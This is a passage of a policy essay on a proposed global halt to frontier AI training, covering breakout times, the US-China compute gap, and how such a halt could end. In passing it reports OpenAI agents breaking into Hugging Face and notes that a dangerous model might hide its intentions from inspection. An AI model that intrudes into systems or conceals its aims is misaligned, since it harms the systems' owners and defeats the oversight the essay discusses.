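On 3 September, about two weeks after announcing its pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The model came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch suggests that a brief pause leaves the machines, staff and plans in place. It does not show how quickly anyone could train a new model, because Astra already existed when the company paused.

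Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain something important after deciding to resume. Restarting a data centre might take days, but training a better model takes longer. A training run at the draft treaty's upper limit would take 29,000 chip-days. By the same calculation, a run a thousand times larger, which is a reasonable stand-in for a frontier model, would take about 29 million.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts the site at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies that Colossus 2 has the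 computing power of about 1.2 million H100s.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, late 2026 | 81,000 | Nearly 12 months |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | Nearly 7 months |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | About 1.2 million | Under 4 weeks |

These times assume that a whole site works on one run at typical efficiency, and they exclude preparation, later training and testing. A Chinese developer could also combine several sites or rent chips abroad. As a rough estimate, an American company might break out of a recent halt in one to three months, and a Chinese developer in six months to a year.

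Both times could shrink during the halt. If the agreement stopped training but allowed construction, new chips alone would cut Horinger's breakout time by more than 40 per cent by early 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability also kept falling by a factor of three each year, by then the site could match today's 10²⁷-operation model in under two months.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects this problem to limit how long a halt could last. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He also worries about an "overhang", unused progress that builds up during restraint and could arrive faster than society can adapt when restraint ends. Specialists leaving for other jobs would slow a restart, but probably by less than these gains would speed it up, unless the halt also limited research and chip production.

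A short breakout time has some benefit for a halt. Because data centres would still be serving customers, an honest party could respond to a breach within weeks, which avoids the standby problem that Kennedy thought insoluble. The value of k would then depend mostly on how soon inspectors noticed the breach. But this protects only a party with enough chips to catch up.

### How America and China would see a freeze

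Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China and that the gap is still widening. The gap in new chips is far larger. Advanced AI chips need fast, high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power. By 2028, Nvidia's lead should shrink to 11 to 1 in memory but grow to 9 to 1 in computing per gigabyte, leaving it about 100 times ahead in total output. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap in the computing they can use by renting and smuggling foreign chips.

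An American government might therefore see a freeze as a waste of its main advantage. Anthropic itself has urged policymakers to lock in a "commanding lead" for democracies by 2028, partly through tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to Amodei's milder proposals. He argues that they would delay America's arrival at superintelligence and hold back its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. China already leads in open-weight models, he says, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months.

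The size of the American lead can also support the opposite conclusion. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that the need for a deal rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models, they would also slow down when those models stopped improving. The United States could then pause briefly without China, although the time available would shrink as Chinese developers found their own methods.

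The Chinese government might see a freeze as a way of keeping China in second place, as Soviet leaders had reason to see the test moratorium in 1958. A halt would give China time to build chips, if the agreement allowed that, but Wang thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from competing closely with the best American ones. A five-year halt would probably end with China still behind.

The United States could also deter a breach more easily than China could. If China broke the halt, it would first have to close a gap of six to nine months, and the United States could use its larger data centres to respond quickly. China could not respond as effectively to an American breach by resuming its own training, so it would need a different threat that the United States found credible, such as trade restrictions.

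An American government that expected to win the race might prefer open competition to a shared halt. In the model's terms, P would be greater than R, so the fraction would be greater than 1 and no response could be fast enough to make holding back worthwhile. Better inspection could not fix that, because the government would have to become less confident of winning or more afraid of what winning might involve.

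## Where do supporters and sceptics of a pause disagree?

A government that feels sure of winning the AI race would reject a halt on any terms. Other sceptics worry about what would happen after governments agreed to one. Some think nobody would ever manage to end it, while others think people would evade it or it would collapse, leaving the world in more danger than before.

Both sides' arguments took shape in 2023, after tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies carried on, and their models are now far more capable, which has weakened some of the sceptics' objections and strengthened others.

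### Would anyone be able to end it?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would adopt legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no predictable end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all intellectual work cheaply. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but he thought an indefinite one would probably do harm. He also thought that campaigning for any kind of pause made an indefinite one more likely.

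He expected governments to keep extending a temporary pause. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, since a dangerous one might hide its intentions even from close inspection. Meanwhile, unused chips and ideas would accumulate, so the jump in ability when the pause ended would look more frightening each year. People who feared for their jobs might also support an extension.

His example of a pause that grew is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and went on to close all its nuclear plants. But Germany had legislated for a phase-out in 2002 and postponed it only months before the accident, so the moratorium revived an old policy that already had an organised movement behind it.

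Barnett also divided past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that governments turned into indefinite bans. His examples of the first were the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. He counted the moratoria on human cloning and on editing heritable human genes among the indefinite bans, along with the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which he said the 1963 treaty codified.

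The 1958 moratorium does not fit that description. It broke down nearly two years before the nuclear powers signed the treaty, which left out the underground tests that the moratorium had covered. Barnett is right that the talks that opened alongside the moratorium eventually produced the treaty. But that happened only after the moratorium had broken down and the Cuban missile crisis had occurred, so the case is better evidence that a failed restraint can return in a narrower form than that a temporary pause becomes law.

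The mistake matters because a list with only two types, moratoriums that end quickly and those that become permanent, leaves out collapse. If those were the only outcomes, a sceptic could prove that an AI halt would become permanent by showing that it would be hard to lift. But a halt that nobody can agree to lift may collapse instead.

The whaling moratorium would have been a better example for Barnett. It was supposed to be temporary, but the original text has stayed in force for 40 years without a later law making the ban permanent. His cloning example also supports his argument, although there is little commercial demand and no military demand for human cloning.

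### The nuclear power comparison

A halt could also end legally but continue in practice. Barnett compares this to American nuclear power. Companies can legally build new reactors, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly, he argues, because regulators could keep tightening the rules with no obvious limit. Similarly, Congress might lift an AI halt but set up a licensing office that never approves an application.

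Besides regulation, large cost overruns and later competition from cheap gas held back new reactors. Utilities had other ways to make electricity, so few customers noticed the lack of new reactors. Most existing reactors kept running, as existing AI models would under a halt on training.

AI developers would resist such a system more than the nuclear power industry does. A utility that can't build a reactor can build a gas plant instead, but an AI company has no substitute for a more capable model. Governments would also find a rival's better model more alarming than a rival's power station. China has built dozens of reactors since 1990 without frightening the United States into matching it.

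In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Airliners also have to pass strict tests, yet manufacturers keep designing them and airlines keep buying them, so strict approval does not by itself freeze an industry. Applicants need to know the standard and have a realistic chance of meeting it, and no AI company could currently be confident of either.

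### The price of a long delay

Barnett's other objection is that a long pause would need frightening enforcement methods. He points out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though most countries would gain by acting together. A country that developed advanced AI while others held back could gain far more than a tax haven does.

Enforcement would also become harder as training became cheaper. Barnett estimated that developers might eventually train a human-level model with about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the number a brain would perform in 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its upper limit at the same figure. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. Barnett thought a decade of continued progress might cancel out even a 1,000 per cent increase in hardware costs caused by an international ban.

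He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, though he called this uncertain. He also feared that the distrust such a state created would outlast it, just as communist rule still affects voting in eastern Germany. In reply, Zach Stein-Perlman, a supporter of pausing, argued that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. That seems right for most democracies, so a pause that needed such methods would probably end.

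### Could developers earn the right to resume?

A halt need not be permanent if developers can resume by showing that their next model is safe. Barnett doubted that they could meet a standard of proof in six months, or perhaps even in centuries. Some supporters want proof. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the same debate, wanted restrictions to continue for ever on any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". Barnett's fear that a halt would become permanent is reasonable under those terms.

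Carlsmith supports restraint but rejects a standard that high. Waiting also has dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, so he thinks governments should keep weighing the benefits of another year of delay against its risks. Developers would then need to show that going ahead was the better bet, which would be hard but possible.

Commercial and military demand gives a better reason to doubt that an AI halt would last forever. Investors are waiting to spend $800 billion a year on AI, and whaling had no comparable demand. They would lobby to end the halt from the first day, and so would generals who feared a rival's secret project.

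But pressure to end a halt may not bring an orderly end. Investors who want it lifted might move their money abroad, and generals who want it lifted might start a secret project. Supporters who cite this pressure to answer fears of a permanent halt are therefore relying on the same forces that make other sceptics expect collapse.

### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued in 2023 that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She assumed that a pause would bind only some countries and would not stop the development of better chips, because she thought anything stronger was politically unrealistic. She also thought that a global pause would create too great a risk of permanent tyranny.

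Her first concern was that a pause would confine safety researchers to old models. They learn by trying a method on a real model, seeing how it fails and correcting it. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so they relied on theory and toy problems. Belrose considered most of that work a failure, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said the same of its own efforts.

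She also expected a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow fourfold during a five-year pause and sixteenfold during a ten-year one. Developers could then train much stronger models almost as soon as the pause ended, with little time to notice and fix the models' faults.

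In the meantime, AI development would move to less careful places. Companies might rent computers abroad to train models illegally, and the researchers least concerned about safety would be the first to join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely. Governments that had not paused would spend more on AI to get ahead during the pause. Safety researchers in the countries that paused might have to wait for official permission to run experiments, because many of these could also make models more capable.

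Her objection about safety research is much weaker now. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show much deception or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their dangers then to learning about human psychology from bacteria, but considers today's models an almost endless source of insight.

The objection would become stronger again during a long halt, because after several years researchers might have learned most of what they could from existing models, and the next generation might fail in new ways. Belrose's argument therefore supports limiting the length of a halt better than it supports never starting one.

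Events have also weakened her case for optimism about alignment. She argued that developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which parents and teachers cannot do with a brain, and that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to cause harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face may not have had a secret long-term plan, but their training had plainly not removed dangerous behaviour.

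### Building the brakes

Carlsmith asks instead what people should do if they discover that they need more time to survive. He writes that anyone who admits this could happen but rules out restraint has a plan that amounts to dying. He therefore wants governments to create the laws, inspections and agreements that would make a halt possible, without waiting to find out whether they will need one.

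He does not promise that a halt would last long, mainly because research into better training methods is hard to police. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, an outsider with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt might slow this progress because fewer people and chips would be devoted to it, but AI that does its own research could speed it up.

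On balance, he thinks a large group of countries could control computing power well enough to prevent the most dangerous training for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful that they could do so for decades. He also accepts that restraint could concentrate power in one international project or one dominant country, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states.

This is a persuasive case for having the option to stop, and a better answer to Belrose than promising a perfect global pause. It is less reassuring about the risk that a halt becomes permanent, because once governments have chip registers, inspectors and the legal power to forbid training, they can keep a halt going for reasons unrelated to safety. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

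### A halt only if everyone stops

In response to the problem of less careful rivals, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company stopping alone would mainly change which company led. It also warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the inspection systems behind earlier arms treaties took decades to build.

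American officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that a slowdown would give China a decisive advantage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives for proposing a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take.

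Amodei made the condition more explicit in a 6 December post, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He opposed a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone but supported a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He considered such a pause very unlikely, and a lasting one even less likely, but still worth attempting.

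Less than a week earlier, Amodei had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are consistent if he thinks a real global pause would be good but never expects one. He considers a looser slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would regulate their own companies while export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation held China back. He also expects China to slow itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's political control.

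A conditional promise addresses Belrose's concern about careless rivals, since nobody has to stop while they continue. It is also easy to make if the condition will probably never be met, so Marcus's suspicion is fair. The best evidence of sincerity would be work that made the condition easier to meet. Anthropic said it would research the necessary verification systems and bring companies and governments together to discuss them. But its support for tighter chip controls makes the condition harder to meet, because it gives China less reason to trust an American proposal.

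### How both fears could come true

The same halt could become permanent in one country and fail in another, much as happened with biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 and did not restart it, while the Soviet Union secretly carried on. Carlsmith uses the Soviet programme to illustrate how hard it would be to rule out secret AI research.

Under an AI halt, courts, auditors, journalists and employees would hold American and European companies to account, but almost nobody could do the same with a secret state laboratory. The law-abiding countries would then suffer all the drawbacks of delay without gaining the safety they had delayed for, and might not find out for years.

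The whaling moratorium already works without every country taking part, and this does little harm. Britain and Australia keep the ban while Norway hunts, but Norway's hunting does not make British citizens less safe. An AI developer outside a halt could gain a lead that others might never close, so the countries observing the halt could not tolerate holdouts as easily.

Countries observing a halt would probably abandon it soon after learning that others had broken it. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion of September 1961. A halt could last in some countries while others broke it only if the breach stayed hidden, remained in dispute, or looked too small to matter. All three are plausible for AI, given how hard it is to find a small training run or agree on what a model can do.

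Governments could avoid this outcome by making each country's duties depend on the others' compliance, but a false alarm could then end the pause. If an unexplained data centre allowed every party to resume training, a government that wanted to leave the agreement would look hard for one.

### Which kind of pause?

People often argue about a pause without saying how long it would last or what would end it. Neither Barnett nor Carlsmith rules out a short pause or wants a permanent one, although they sound like opponents.

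| | A year or two | Until developers show that it is safe to go on | No planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barnett** | Unsure | Doubts that developers could ever prove safety | Against |
| **Belrose** | Against any version she considers realistic | Expects politics, not safety, to decide when it ends | Against |
| **Carlsmith** | Probably worthwhile | In favour, if the standard is reachable and applies at each new stage | Against, and doubts that it would hold |
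| **Amodei** | Only if it is global and verifiable | Wants governments to block individual models that fail safety tests | Against |
| **Lifland** | Thinks it too short | In favour, starting as soon as possible | Not his aim |

Lifland and Carlsmith also disagree about how safe AI must be before development continues. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which he expects to take many years. Carlsmith would sometimes go ahead despite a significant remaining risk, if further waiting would do more harm. Both men could sign a treaty that halted training "until it is safe" without defining "safe", and then disagree for a decade about when to resume.

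### What evidence could settle

Other disagreements are about facts, and the most politically important is over how China would behave. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI R&D first, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei opposes the United States pausing first.

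Official statements, which were hostile on both sides in September, can't settle whether China would match a pause. A short American pause, announced in advance, would provide better evidence. The United States is perhaps six to nine months ahead, so it could stop for a few weeks without giving up its lead and see whether China responded. China might see the pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. Carlsmith points out that a government also takes a risk if it treats its rival's cheating as certain, because doing so can cause the rival to cheat.

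Supporters and sceptics also disagree about whether safety researchers mainly need more time or stronger models to study. This is easier to test, because researchers could apply safety methods developed on last year's models to this year's. If the methods usually worked, time spent on existing models would prepare researchers for the next ones, and a halt would do little harm to safety research. Frequent failures would support Belrose's view that safety research has to advance alongside the models. But they would also be a reason to fear the next model, which would complicate using them to argue for speed.

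Better evidence about the size of the danger could change some minds too. Barnett wrote that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and that he would accept the police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent. He opposed a long pause partly because he did not think the arguments available in 2023 came close to showing that.

### Who pays for waiting?

No experiment can show how much weight to give people alive now compared with people who might live later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay depending on whom he counts. About two decades ago, he considered everyone who might ever live and suggested that a delay of over ten million years could be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. According to Carlsmith's summary, Bostrom's 2026 analysis considered only people alive today and found that a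 delay of more than a few years was generally not worthwhile.

Barnett distrusts the older argument, partly because it treats present people as replaceable. On that argument, nothing is lost if everyone alive dies and an equally good civilisation takes their place. It also assumes that a civilisation that waited a million years would still build a future as valuable as the one we would build. Barnett gives much more weight to living people who might miss cures for ageing and disease.

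A simple calculation shows how these values affect the length of a halt. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster starts at 20 per cent, and each year of research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year removes 5 percentage points, the second 3.75, and the third about 2.8. Another year of waiting is worthwhile, roughly, if it removes more risk than it adds in other ways. Carlsmith gives three possible figures for the yearly risk of waiting.

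| Yearly risk of waiting | Best delay if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year | Best delay if it removes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5%**: Bostrom's figure for the chance that someone with 40 years left dies | None | 3 years |
| **0.75%**: the share of the world's population that dies each year | 10 years | 7 years |
| **0.1%**: the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI | 29 years | 14 years |

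The best length of delay depends at least as much on whose risk is counted as on how fast research goes. People who agreed on every fact could still want anything from no halt to one of nearly 30 years. Fast research can also shorten the best delay, because it removes the large risks sooner.

The calculation overstates the case for delay by assuming that the halt works perfectly and ends on the right day, but it also overstates the case for speed by assuming that safe superintelligence would abolish ordinary death and every other threat to civilisation. Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years would pass a test of this kind in an ideal world. He adds that people who care about AI safety have been too slow to admit another trade-off, between the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that an authoritarian government uses it to rule for ever.

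### What if nobody agrees on how to end it?

Drafters of a halt would need different terms to address each of the sceptics' two fears. If the halt expires automatically, it cannot become permanent through neglect, but a party that dislikes it can wait for it to end. A company could collect chips, prepare data and keep its specialists on the payroll so that it could start training the day the halt ended. If the halt continues until the parties agree to change it, a dissatisfied party gains nothing by waiting, so it has more reason to cheat or leave.

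If a halt expires unless the United States and China both vote to renew it, either country can end it by refusing. Either could instead prolong the halt if lifting it required both votes. The whaling ban follows the second rule, except that keeping it in place takes a minority of member countries rather than just one. A country that expected to fall behind during a halt would be wise to insist that it expire by default, while its rival would probably prefer that it continue.

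Doubt about renewal can also weaken a halt long before the vote. In the earlier model of a breach, the prize for training alone is 5 and each period is worth 0.9 of the one before. If the halt would otherwise last for ever, a party holds back as long as others can respond within six periods. If the halt instead has a one-in-ten chance of lapsing anyway each period, the party multiplies 0.9 by the 0.9 chance that it survives, so each period is worth 0.81 of the one before. The threshold is still 0.5, and since 0.81³ is about 0.53 and 0.81⁴ is about 0.43, others now have to respond within three periods.

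If each period lasts three months, the halt has about a one-in-three chance of lapsing each year, which is plausible for a measure that depends on Congress. A fixed expiry date also makes breaches harder to deter near the end. If others need 18 months to respond, a party that breaks the halt in its last 18 months will never face a response.

A moratorium does not always collapse when it expires, though. Eisenhower's suspension lapsed at the end of 1959, and none of the three powers tested for another 20 months. Governments were free to resume once the promise expired, but they still needed a reason to, and AI companies would already have a reason to resume training.

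### Tests for resuming

Drafters could tie the end of a halt to the state of safety research instead of a date or a vote. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, would have a developer pause certain research when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. The developer would notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all then study the danger, take precautions and resume only if stated conditions hold. The process could repeat whenever another model fails.

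Agreeing in advance on a test for lifting the halt would give everyone something to aim for, which the American nuclear industry felt it lacked. But it is hard to write a test that will still make sense later. Amodei reports that when Anthropic set itself fixed lists of safety requirements, items that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. A company can revise its list in a week, but a treaty might be stuck with the wrong one for years, and governments that wanted to keep the halt could refuse to update it.

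Someone also has to judge whether a model has passed the test. Inside one country, a regulator can read a company's confidential safety case without passing it to competitors. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. If an international panel examined an American model, the United States would assume that any secrets the panel saw would reach China. Those secrets could help a hidden Chinese project and so shorten the time that the halt could safely last. He mentions neutral evaluators and AI-assisted checks as possible answers, but is not confident that either would work.

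### Raising the limit in steps

Under staged limits, a regulator might allow a training run somewhat larger than any before, study the result and then decide about the next, instead of making one enormous decision. Carlsmith prefers this to a single pause followed by a race, because developers would have to meet a safety standard at every stage. The regulator could also relax the standard if unapproved projects were catching up.

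Lifting the limits in small steps would reduce the sudden jump that Belrose feared, because developers could not use all their accumulated chips at once. But she doubted that this would eliminate the jump. Unless the halt also restricted chip development, the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a halt. She also expected politicians to lift the limits hastily or haphazardly.

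Restraints that are easy to accept may delay AI progress very little. Lifland estimated the effect of making companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one, generously assuming that the rule covered every small improvement from January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks, if the company kept it up throughout. If a company put off a large training run by six weeks but let other research continue, dangerous abilities would arrive only two or three days later. All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but if they are roughly right, a halt on large training runs alone could be expensive and achieve little.

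| Design | What happens if the parties cannot agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed expiry** | Training resumes on a known date | Parties prepare to race, and late breaches meet no response |
| **Renewal votes** | Training resumes when a vote fails | Doubt about each vote weakens restraint beforehand |
| **Continuation by default** | The halt stays | One side can prolong it indefinitely, so the other may leave |
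| **Stated tests** | The halt stays until a judge finds that a developer has passed | Tests go out of date, and rivals may not trust the judge |
| **Staged limits** | The current limit stays | Every step is another chance for delay or lobbying |

Governments can combine these designs. They could keep the limit in force by default, let a regulator raise it one step when a developer passes the tests, and require the regulator to have its powers renewed every few years. A regulator that needed renewal would have some reason to show that it was willing to approve increases as well as refuse them.

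The combination carries a risk that the whaling commission discovered by accident. If the regulator's powers lapsed while the limit remained, nobody could approve anything, and the halt would continue because its elaborate procedure for ending no longer worked. The drafters would have to say in the text what happens to the limit when the regulator closes.
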